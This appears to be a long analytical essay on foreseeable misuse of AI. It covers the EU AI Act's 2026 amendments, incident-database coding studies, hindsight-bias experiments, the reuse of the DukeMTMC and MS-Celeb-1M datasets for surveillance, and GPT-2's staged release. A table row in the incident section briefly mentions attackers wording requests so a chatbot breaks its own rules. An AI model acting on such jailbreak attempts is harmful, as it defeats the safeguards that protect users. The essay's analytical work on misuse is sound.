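The definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 3(13) does not mention crime. Lawmakers borrowed the phrase from product safety law, where the typical misuser is a factory worker who reaches past a machine's guard to clear a jam. Recital 65 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, still refers to "readily predictable human behaviour". One could argue from this history that the term covers error, impatience and habit but not crime. A criminal chooses freely, often after looking for something that nobody has thought to prevent, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame one person for what another deliberately did. Without some such limit, a carmaker would have to plan for the use of its cars in bank robberies.

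The wording contains no such limit, though, and crime can be easier to predict than error. Someone who downloads a popular voice model will almost certainly use it for fraud, even though nobody can predict who. Carmakers similarly fit immobilisers because they expect some people to try to steal cars.

In July 2026 the EU's lawmakers adopted a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate material showing identifiable people without their consent. Recital 12 of the amending law, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that the ban covers any system that its provider intends for this purpose. It also covers a system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. These must account for foreseeable misuse, including deliberate and often criminal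 misuse by people who get around the filters without "significant technical modification". Recitals are not binding on their own, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* describes the prohibitions in much the same terms.

The recital limits the ban on use to deployers who intend to make such material, so accidents are excluded. The same image can therefore put both the provider and the deployer in breach, the provider because it should have expected the image and the deployer because he intended to make it. Euronews (2026) reports that the main burden moves from users to companies, and quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, as explaining that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here". The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone acting in a "personal non-professional activity", although Euronews lists users among those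 affected by the ban. A teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph therefore seems to be a matter for national criminal law, while the app's provider is subject to the AI Act.

The word "reproducible" makes the test for providers workable, because an inspector can enter the same request and see whether the image appears again, without having to decide what the provider could have imagined. The test would work less well for voice fraud. The fraudster's recording may sound just like one that a patient would make, and it becomes criminal only when someone uses it to deceive, so the provider has to foresee a scheme. It seems fair to expect providers to foresee a kind of scheme when the motive is obvious and people already know of cases, but not the details of the next one.

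Recital 12 also ties a provider's duty to correct reported misuse to how it released the system. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can quickly add a filter. If it has published the model, it cannot alter the copies people already have, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on its judgement before release. Its duty to correct misuse after release may also be lighter.

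### Sorting risks and incidents by intent

If foreseeability depends partly on known cases, someone has to collect and classify them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 anticipated risks from 74 earlier lists and frameworks, and codes 1,480 of them by cause. One code covers intent. A risk is *intentional* if it is an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal", *unintentional* if it is an unexpected one, and *other* if the source does not make the intention clear.

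Under these definitions, Strategic Bomber intends the children's deaths because he expects them. The codes separate risks by what someone expected, so a maker who publishes a model knowing that some fraud will follow could also be coded as "intentional". Using the repository to count malicious acts could therefore include cases where no one meant harm.

Slattery and colleagues coded 35 per cent of the risks as intentional, 35 per cent as unintentional and about 30 per cent as unclear. Risks of power centralisation, in which AI concentrates wealth or control in a few hands, split almost evenly between the three codes, at 35, 33 and 31 per cent. This is understandable, since a company can come to dominate a market because it set out to or because customers liked its product. But a competition authority would respond differently to the two cases, and there is little in the literature on how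 to tell them apart. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent coders would assign the same codes.

Hoffmann (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggested six ways in which AI leads to harm in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. The paper draws on more than 200 past cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on news reports.

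| Mechanism | Who means harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developer and user | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | User only | Members of the forum 4chan fake celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker | Hackers word their requests so that a chatbot breaks its own rules |
| AI failures | Nobody | An algorithm in Arkansas wrongly cuts disabled people's hours of home care |
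| Failures of human oversight | Nobody | Reviewers trust software that flags 97% of English test recordings as suspicious, and Britain cancels visas |
| Integration harm | Nobody | A scheduling tool at Starbucks works as planned and leaves staff with unpredictable hours |

The first two rows correspond to the right-hand column of the voice model's table. One covers a shared purpose and the other malicious reuse, but the two proved hard to separate in real cases. Hoffmann drew 200 further incidents at random and found that AI failures had contributed to 89 of them. In 48 of the 200, somebody had used AI to do harm, but Hoffmann could not determine whether they had misused an ordinary model or used one built for the purpose, because outsiders can rarely identify the model. Malicious reuse requires both a malicious user and an innocent maker, and these incidents, nearly a quarter of the sample,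 gave evidence only of the user's malice.

Developers who had been negligent or had ignored an obvious danger were similarly hard to classify. Hoffmann describes intention as a spectrum and classes these borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is fair to developers, whose deliberations are usually private, but it must also have contributed to the finding that most incidents were unintentional. If a company concealed a harmful purpose well enough, these figures would count the incident as unintentional.

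Hoffmann still has good reason to separate the categories, because banning an app can stop harm by design, while preventing misuse means restricting a tool that honest people also use. A filter that stops a chatbot from writing fraudulent emails will probably also block some legitimate ones, since the sender's intent may not be clear from the text alone.

### The Act's terms applied to 9,001 incidents

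In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (November 2026) used the AI Act's own terms to classify 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. A language model coded each incident using a written codebook. On 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder had a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

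For each incident, the coder first states the system's intended purpose, preferably in words that the source attributes to the provider, and then decides whether the use that led to the harm was within that purpose. If it was not, the code is *misuse*, even if the system worked as designed, and the coder notes whether a deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. The coder may choose *unclear* only when the material does not show how anyone used the system. Allmendinger and colleagues warn against copying the purpose from the databases, because the entries for misuse cases often give "the misuser's aim" instead of the provider's.

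They also instruct coders not to judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, "which is a legal question". In effect, coders apply only the first half of Article 3(13), which compares the use with the provider's description, and not the second, which concerns what the provider could expect. This is prudent, since a news story about a scam rarely contains evidence of what the company knew. But it means even the largest collection coded in the Act's terms cannot show how much misuse was foreseeable.

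Misuse in this sense does not require malice. Allmendinger and colleagues record malice with a separate label for the type of risk, taken from the AI Risk Repository. Its domain "malicious actors and misuse" covers harm that a person causes by deliberately turning AI against others. They report totals for this label but not for the one based on intended purpose. The domain accounts for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, or 43 per cent. In Hoffmann's sample, unintentional harm was more common. The two counts are weak evidence that deliberate harm has grown, because about two thirds of the incidents in the newer collection come from a monitor of news stories, and crimes are newsworthy.

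Allmendinger and colleagues then examined whether companies had warned of these harms. Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The team compared the incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. In 1,901 incidents, a company that had provided or deployed the system had filed both before and after the event. These matched incidents fell into four groups:

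| Did filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Malicious actors and misuse fell from 43 per cent of all incidents to 8 per cent of the matched ones, while failures and limitations of the systems themselves rose from 13 to 30 per cent. Of the 3,828 malicious cases, 1,706 had no provider or deployer on record, so there was no company filing to check. A scam victim, for example, may never learn which program produced the voice on the phone.

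Filings mentioned the risk type neither before nor after the event in 42 per cent of the matched cases of fraud, scams and manipulation. That figure is based on fewer than 100 cases, since 8 per cent of 1,901 is about 150 incidents, and 64 of those concerned disinformation and surveillance. It is also lower than the 50 per cent for all incidents. It still surprised the team, who expected fraud to worry investors as system failures do, and filings omitted the risk in only 33 per cent of system failures. They suggest that the victims bear the loss, while American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. For harms to society such as disinformation, where no single victim can easily sue, filings omitted the risk in 98 per cent of cases.

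A filing is a poor guide to what a company's engineers foresaw. A company may leave out a risk that it knows well but considers too small to matter to investors, or include one because everybody else does. At the end of 2022, only one company in the study warned that AI could be used for cyberattacks or weapons, but by the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent did. Companies began to mention a new type of risk 972 times, and only 6 per cent of these additions followed a similar incident of the company's own in the previous year. The companies were probably reacting to ChatGPT and the publicity around it. Nearly half of a sample of matched warnings were general, like Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed." Model cards, the short documents that makers publish with their models, should be closer to what the makers expected.

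The filings have the advantage of being dated. Allmendinger and colleagues dated each incident from the start of the harm where they could, because databases often record incidents months later. When they used the database date for every incident, 106 more appeared to have had advance warning, but the companies had issued those warnings after the harm began.

### Foreseeability judged after the event

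People make a similar mistake when they look back on an event and assume they knew at the time what they have learned since. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group of 20 did not know the result. Four other groups of 20 each read that a different outcome had occurred, then judged how likely all four had been.

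The uninformed group gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, and students who believed that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The effect occurred whether or not the reported outcome was true. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38 per cent, against 21 per cent in the uninformed group. Across all of Fischhoff's stories, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability by about 11 percentage points on average.

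Some increase in the probability people give an outcome after learning that it happened would be reasonable, since an event that has happened was probably not very unlikely. Fischhoff therefore asked participants in a second experiment to answer as if they did not know the result, and in a third to answer as uninformed students would. Participants in both experiments still gave the reported outcome too high a probability, so people apparently cannot set aside what they know when asked to.

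In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how this affects judgements of negligence. In their scenario, a city had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter, when debris could collect under it and cause a flood. The operator would cost about $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator was worth the cost if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 per cent.

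One group considered the evidence as if at a planning hearing before any flood, and 24 per cent thought the city should hire the operator. Another group considered parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and 57 per cent found the city negligent for not having hired one. A third group also judged the case after the flood. The judge warned them about hindsight and advised them to think of other ways events could have gone, but this made no significant difference.

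A provider that assesses misuse before release does not yet know the outcome, like the participants in the planning hearing. An authority that investigates after a scandal does know it, like those in the trial, but has to apply the same words, "reasonably foreseeable", to the same decision. Anyone judging foreseeability for an incident database would also know the outcome, which is another reason to leave that judgement out of the codebook.

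The number of possible schemes makes this worse for malicious reuse. Suppose a maker lists 30 schemes and correctly gives each a 3 per cent chance of occurring within a year. If the schemes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60 per cent. If one does occur, an investigator would find it in the maker's own files, described and dismissed as unlikely, and would be tempted to call it obvious. Incident databases add to the temptation because they leave out the schemes that nobody tried.

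Documents written before the release are the best protection against hindsight, but a company that expects investigators to read its risk assessment has a motive to write down less. Article 9 partly counters this for high-risk systems, because a provider with no documented risk assessment has already broken the law. An authority could also tell outside experts what the provider knew at the time, but not what happened, and ask them which misuses they would expect. Experts who haven't heard of the case may be hard to find after a scandal.

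## Face-recognition datasets reused after their withdrawal

In 2016, two research teams released DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, datasets of images of people, and each team published a paper explaining what its dataset was for. Both datasets became popular with researchers around the world, including some at Chinese surveillance companies and military universities. The makers withdrew both in 2019, but other people went on using them, mostly through altered copies.

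### Collection, terms and withdrawal

In March 2014 Carlo Tomasi, a computer scientist at Duke University, and his colleagues set up eight cameras on campus when students would be walking between classes. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), each camera recorded 85 minutes of video, and the released dataset, DukeMTMC, contained more than 2 million frames showing about 2,000 people. The team wanted to improve multi-camera tracking, in which software follows many people as they pass from one camera's view to the next. The dataset gave researchers a *benchmark*, a shared test for comparing their programs. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the work. The licence let anyone copy and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes if they credited the makers and passed on the same terms.

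Duke's ethics board had approved filming in a defined indoor space and sharing the data only with researchers who asked for it, but the team filmed outdoors and put all the data on a public website. In a letter to the student newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), Tomasi apologised and wrote that he had thought he was following the board's guidelines. Posters at every entrance to the area had described the research and told people how to have their data erased, and nobody had asked. He added that he had never worked on facial recognition and that his group was "uninterested in determining personal identity from images".

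Microsoft's researchers did want to identify people. In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set other researchers the task of recognising one million celebrities from their faces. The team scraped about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people from the web, and Microsoft released them for the task with a list of names for which others could find more pictures. Guo and colleagues expected the work to help with image search, captions and news video analysis. They mentioned criminal identification only to explain that security departments cannot share their own photographs. Microsoft's terms allowed non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution.

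Nobody had asked the "celebrities" for their consent, and many were not famous. They included hundreds of journalists and several critics of surveillance, such as the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. The technology writer Adam Greenfield, whose face was also in the dataset, told the Financial Times, "I am in no sense a public person." The Irish Times republished the report as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* (2019).

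Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, identified the datasets' users by reading the papers that cited them. For DukeMTMC he verified 143 citations from China, nearly half of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included two military academies and the companies Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk, all of which had supplied facial recognition software to Chinese police. Megvii and SenseTime, which also used MS-Celeb-1M, sold equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the authorities were tracking Uyghurs and other Muslims and holding them in internment camps. But *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) also lists the US Department of Homeland Security, IBM and Microsoft among the users or sponsors of research on the Duke footage.

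The Financial Times published these findings in April 2019. Duke closed its website on 25 April, citing the breach of the ethics protocol, and a university spokesman wrote that "we have no way of knowing how it was used". Microsoft also closed its site, "because the research challenge is over". Neither told the people who already had the data to stop using it.

### What withdrawal failed to reach

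In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) measured how much the withdrawals achieved. They looked for papers that used DukeMTMC or MS-Celeb-1M, either directly or through a *derivative*, which is a new dataset built from the original images or a model already trained on them (a *pretrained model*). They listed the derivatives they could find, then used Semantic Scholar to collect papers that cited the research behind the original datasets or the more popular derivatives. By December 2020 they had collected 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC and 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M.

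A citation does not prove that anyone used the data. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) still cites the DukeMTMC paper, for example, but that paper also introduced ways of scoring tracking software, which a researcher can adopt without touching the footage. Peng therefore read about a fifth of the papers and recorded which version of the data, if any, each had used. For papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, the sample contained these uses:

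| | Original dataset | Derived datasets | Pretrained models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | 1 | 72 | 0 | 73 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 11 | 17 | 26 | 54 |

Multiplying the totals by five gives an estimate of about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in that year. The real numbers were probably higher, because the team could not find every derivative and companies do not publish all their work. But some of the research must have started before April 2019, so the figures don't mean that hundreds of groups knowingly ignored a withdrawal.

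Even if Duke had erased every copy of the original videos, it would have affected only one of the 73 uses in the first row. Sixty-three of the others used DukeMTMC-ReID, a derived dataset that stayed available.

The original MS-Celeb-1M remained in circulation too. In *Microsoft Celeb*, Harvey reports that it reappeared on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents in June 2019. That October, a face recognition competition with prize money from Huawei offered contestants a 25-gigabyte download of the dataset's faces. In November, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper using the dataset and released a smaller version of it.

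The original licence terms were often lost when the datasets were reused. Peng and colleagues found that all four of the DukeMTMC derivatives they checked kept the ban on commercial use, as did four of seven datasets derived from MS-Celeb-1M. But of 21 online repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three kept the ban. Nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence at all. Closing the Microsoft site made the problem worse by removing the official copy of the terms, which prohibited redistribution. On discussion sites, programmers asked whether they could sell products built on models trained with non-commercial data. One person replied that more or less everyone assumed the restrictions did not carry over, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it is consistent with the missing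 licences.

The withdrawal was also poorly publicized. Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, but the dataset's own web address returned an error message. When Tiny Images, another dataset, was withdrawn, its creators asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Such a notice would not deter a police contractor, but it would make later users' intentions easier to judge, because anyone who read it and kept using the data would be doing so knowingly. Without one, a doctoral student who downloaded DukeMTMC-ReID in 2020 may never have heard that the original dataset had been withdrawn.

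### From the campus to a product

Outsiders can partly trace a link between DukeMTMC and the Chinese company CloudWalk's technology. Harvey's list of DukeMTMC users includes a 2018 CloudWalk paper on *re-identification*, which means matching pictures of the same pedestrian from different cameras, and a 2019 trade press article about the company's re-identification technology.

| Step | What happened | What the Duke team could see | What it could control |
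|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The team filmed the campus and published the video | Its own plans and, had it required requests, each user's name | The filming, the licence and who got access |
| Derivative | Other researchers cropped pedestrians out of the video to make DukeMTMC-ReID | Derivatives that it knew of, which it listed on its website | The terms that copies had to carry, but not the copies themselves |
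| Trained model | CloudWalk's researchers developed a re-identification method and published the results | The paper, but not necessarily the model | Very little, since the licence did not clearly cover trained models |
| Product | CloudWalk promoted re-identification as a technology it could offer | Publicity, but not the customers | Nothing |

The later links are less certain. CloudWalk probably used the cropped version, which was the usual one for this task, but Harvey's list does not distinguish it from the original. The product may also have contained nothing learned from Duke's students, since a company could train its commercial system on its own recordings and use the Duke images only to find out which method works best. The dataset would still have improved the product, and deleting it later could not undo that improvement.

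The ethics board's condition that researchers request access would have helped most at the first step, when the team still controlled everything. Tomasi would have known who wanted the footage and could have refused a surveillance company. Still, one approved university group could have made and posted the crops, which would have put the team back at the second step. The board could not have objected to what police might do with better tracking because under US rules, as Peng and colleagues note, such boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces.

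### The case for ordinary use

Harvey did more than anyone to expose these uses, but he writes that they "align perfectly with the original intent" of DukeMTMC, which was to advance tracking. He adds that Chinese companies used the dataset for the same technical reasons as Americans and Europeans. He lists the CloudWalk paper a second time under IBM and IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies.

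The makers' publications support him. Their 2016 paper proposed measures for applications such as "sports, security, or surveillance", and a 2017 follow-up described how to analyse crowds and social gatherings for surveillance and security. *DukeMTMC4ReID* (2017), a second re-identification dataset that other researchers made from the Duke footage with money from Homeland Security, attributes the growth of re-identification research to its "broad use in security and surveillance applications". More recently, ROSE Lab worked with Singapore's defence technology agency on the *NTU-Outdoor-38 Person ReID Dataset*, which contains images from real surveillance cameras on a university campus.

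One derivative did go beyond what Tomasi said he wanted. QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising faces at low resolution, used images from DukeMTMC and received some funding from a company that supplies police forces. Face recognition usually aims to identify people, which tracking them across a campus doesn't require.

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), published in Nature in 2025, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues argue that research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, normally ends up being used for surveillance. They examined more than 19,000 papers presented at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite such papers. They first read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. In this sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people, their bodies or the places where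 they live and move. Only one paper and one patent dealt solely with something non-human.

From this reading they compiled a list of words that indicate surveillance, checked each word against ten patents, and counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of the words. In the 1990s, 664 papers led to patents, and half of these papers led to at least one surveillance patent. In the 2010s, 2,327 papers led to patents, and 79 per cent of them led to at least one surveillance patent. The number of papers that led to surveillance patents rose from about 330 to about 1,840.

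Counting a paper if any of its patents contains a listed word makes the share look high. About half of the patents, 11,000 of 23,000, contained one. If each patent has an even chance of containing a listed word, independently of the others, a paper with one patent has a 50 per cent chance of being counted and a paper with two has a 75 per cent chance. Some of the rise could therefore have come from an increase in patents per paper. The definition of surveillance is also broad enough that traffic-modelling software could qualify. A patent may also cite a paper only as background, or describe something that nobody builds. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) uses the more cautious wording that most of the patents "can be used in surveillance technologies".

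Kalluri and colleagues claim that researchers had "fully anticipated" the uses the study found, because it relied on the papers' and patents' own descriptions. This claim is fair for the papers that describe watching people, but much weaker for the large count, which depends on patent applicants' wording. The study found papers that never mention human data but led to patents for monitoring people, and an applicant's intentions are poor evidence of what a researcher expected years earlier.

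The study is more persuasive about language. Researchers often call the people in their pictures "objects", which makes it harder for readers, and perhaps for the researchers themselves, to notice that the work could be used for surveillance. Tomasi's letter does this too, describing his subject as the motion of "objects in video, whether they are people, cars, fish or other". His methods may well work on things other than people, but his team filmed students.

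### The case for malicious reuse

People who call this malicious reuse can point to the final user's intent. A police force that tracks Uyghurs in order to detain them intends harm, as did the ministry that jailed its critics, and official approval doesn't excuse this if human rights law is the standard. The datasets' makers had no such aim, so the case appears to meet both halves of the definition.

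Some of the research was also more closely connected to the harm than benchmark testing is. SenseTime's researchers used MS-Celeb-1M for a paper on inferring race and features such as narrow eyes from photographs. Harvey points out that such software could help target ethnic groups by their appearance. SenseTime was supplying surveillance to the authorities in Xinjiang until April 2019.

Nobody has shown that a system in Xinjiang contained anything learned from either dataset. The published evidence is that certain companies used the data in research and also sold surveillance systems there. The person who reused the dataset was also rarely the one who would detain anybody. An engineer may have wanted only to beat a rival's score, in which case any harm to Uyghurs was at most a side effect that he foresaw. He would be malicious only under the wider notion of intent, which counts foreseen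 side effects and could also cover the datasets' makers. His employer is harder to excuse if it promised the police that its cameras would pick out Uyghurs, because picking them out was then part of its plan.

On this evidence, most of the documented reuse was ordinary use, and "malicious reuse" fits only systems that someone built or ran to persecute people. If surveillance were counted as DukeMTMC's primary use, and as a harmful one, Kaffee and colleagues' definition would exclude the dataset from the category altogether.

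The people in the pictures have a separate complaint about privacy, which doesn't depend on what any reuser wanted. The Duke team meant to film passers-by, because its dataset needed people in it. It did not aim to film them without their consent, since signed forms from all 2,000 would have served its purpose just as well. But the loss of privacy still began with the makers, and would have been a reason to withdraw the dataset even if it had only been reused for harmless work such as research on fish. The posters don't answer this complaint, and the people in MS-Celeb-1M had no posters at all. A student who saw a poster at Duke could object to the study, but could hardly have guessed that the footage would help Chinese military academies test their software.

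### What the makers should have expected

If surveillance was the ordinary use, the Duke team could have foreseen it without imagining how criminals think. The team had named surveillance as an application, and the main buyers of surveillance technology are governments, some of which persecute their citizens. The team needed to decide before filming whether better tracking was worth the risk of helping those governments. Restricting access would have done little to reduce that risk, because honest researchers publish better methods that police in any country can read about.

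To anticipate malicious reuse, the makers of DukeMTMC had to foresee particular actors, which became easier with time. When they recorded the footage in 2014, few computer scientists in North Carolina would have thought of Xinjiang. In 2017, Megvii announced at a trade fair in the region's capital that it would provide technical support to a public security video laboratory there. By 2018, Human Rights Watch had repeatedly warned about surveillance in China, and Megvii's researchers were describing their progress on DukeMTMC in a paper with the dataset's name in the title. More than 90 Chinese projects acknowledged using the dataset that year. A maker who read the citations could have connected the dataset to surveillance in Xinjiang well before the Financial Times did.

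Peng and colleagues recommend stewardship, in which makers keep checking how people use a dataset, update its terms and require permission for unusual derivatives. They assume that researchers will cooperate, and they exclude "callous or malicious users" from the proposal's scope. That is a large omission if the concern is that the data could be used for persecution, although a maker who follows citations would at least learn when to stop distributing the data.

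*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes standard documents to accompany datasets, acknowledges that dataset creators cannot anticipate "every possible use (or misuse)". This is true, but it excuses only failures to foresee unusual uses, and police suppliers' demand for software that tracks pedestrians from camera to camera was not unusual. Microsoft could have learned of the commercial and military interest in MS-Celeb-1M from its own researchers. A Beijing company won a competition that Microsoft's research division ran on the dataset in 2017, and researchers affiliated with Microsoft in Asia used the faces in a paper co-written with colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology.

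## GPT-2: a forecast of malicious use and what followed

In February 2019, the AI laboratory OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2, declined to publish the full version, and described the harm it expected others to do with the model. Few developers write down such expectations before a release. Three of the seven people who signed the announcement had helped write a much broader forecast of malicious AI use a year earlier. Both documents have a date and make fairly specific predictions, so readers can compare them with what people have done since.

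### From capabilities to threats

Twenty-six people at universities, think tanks, OpenAI and other organisations wrote the earlier forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), after a workshop in Oxford in 2017. It defines malicious use "loosely" as any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and leaves out biased algorithms, mass unemployment and races between parties who mean no harm. The definition depends only on the user's intent, as does Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse. The report covers technology that already existed or was plausible within five years (by early 2023).

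The forecast starts from general properties of AI. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person (efficiency), and extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times (scalability). Software spreads fast, and researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within weeks. Some systems outperform every human at a task. AI systems can also keep an attacker anonymous and far from the victim, and they have weaknesses, such as misreading a slightly altered stop sign.

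Spear phishing is the main example of how these properties lead to a threat. The attacker poses as a friend or colleague and writes a message tailored to one person. It works better than ordinary phishing, but somebody has to choose the target, study their contacts and write convincingly, so it costs too much to do in bulk. If software does the research and writing, people who could not afford the labour can carry out these attacks, even if they don't speak the victim's language. Gangs that could already afford it can send far more messages, and attacking less lucrative targets becomes worthwhile. In the risk sum for malicious reuse, both the probability that an actor takes part and the harm each one does increase.

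Brundage and colleagues concluded that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones (such as convincing imitations of a particular person's voice), and make the typical attack more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. Their reasoning concerns what attackers can do or afford, except for the suggestion that anonymity and distance would make people more willing to attack. They supported this suggestion only indirectly, with evidence that military drone operators, who must still watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress.

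The scenarios in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* range from chatbots that win a victim's trust over a long conversation to a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a German ministry, recognises the finance minister and explodes. Its authors did not intend them as "definitive forecasts", and they expected people to invent unforeseen misuses. In early 2018 they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within twelve months.

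Some of these predictions are still impossible to check. Testing whether attacks have become harder to trace would require comparable counts from before and after, and such counts leave out attacks that went unnoticed. A scenario that names an activity and the sort of person who would carry it out is easier to check.

### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI hoped that such models would lead to writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition. It also named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or faked posts for social media, and mass-producing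 spam and phishing messages. It said there might be others "we can't yet anticipate".

OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code, though it knew that some other researchers could reproduce them. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

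| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's view of the risk at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The larger versions were too open to malicious use to publish |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the smallest, but many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and people found its text convincing |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

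(OpenAI first gave the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million, and those figures still circulate.)

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that replicating the model would take at least a couple of months. He reasoned that GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight processors a month to train, so 80 processors should be able to train it in a month. Ten rented servers at about $5,300 each would cost some $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By the end of August, two master's students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own version. According to Hackaday's *AI Poised to Turn the Internet Into Gibberish* (2019), they used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google.

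Withholding the model therefore delayed two students with a generous sponsor by roughly six months, and would probably have delayed a government by less. By November other groups had released larger language models, but OpenAI finished its staged release anyway to give the field a complete example. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 review of release methods, reports that some people still recommend staging, though there is no standard timetable. It says that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

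### What the partners measured

OpenAI used the intervals between releases to let outside researchers study the larger versions. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether they found news articles credible. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had helped to select the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. The result is therefore good evidence about propaganda that a person has selected, but weaker evidence about unsupervised mass production, which was OpenAI's main worry.

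In a later Cornell survey, the 355-million version scored 6.07 out of ten for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the last increase was small and made it more inclined to publish. That comparison was sensible in November, when anyone could already download the 774-million version and nobody could recall it. But OpenAI had released that version itself in August, in an announcement that described the credibility findings as a reason for more caution. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version released in May, more than four times the increase that OpenAI weighed in November. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can reach almost any level of risk through a series of small increases.

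The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on new texts, to write from four positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each. The test did not establish whether the propaganda would have recruited anyone, which is hard to test ethically.

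The remaining hope was to detect GPT-2's text automatically. OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but considered this too low for the program to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, because people write most of the text on a website. If GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of a million posts, a detector that misclassified 5 per cent of both real and fake posts would catch 950 fakes but also flag 49,950 real posts, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged posts would be fake. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, half of the flagged posts would be fake, and at 99.99 per cent, about nine in ten. Fine-tuning made GPT-2's text even harder to recognise, and a serious propagandist would probably fine-tune the model.

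### The charge of hype

Many language researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated. Packt Hub collected their tweets, including one in which the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI's policy director, "You hype it up like it has never been done before." She also accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* concedes that embargoes are ordinary practice but says an honest headline would have announced an improved text generator. In TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019), the researcher Zachary Lipton describes the work as "now-standard tools" applied to an interesting new dataset, with an impressive result.

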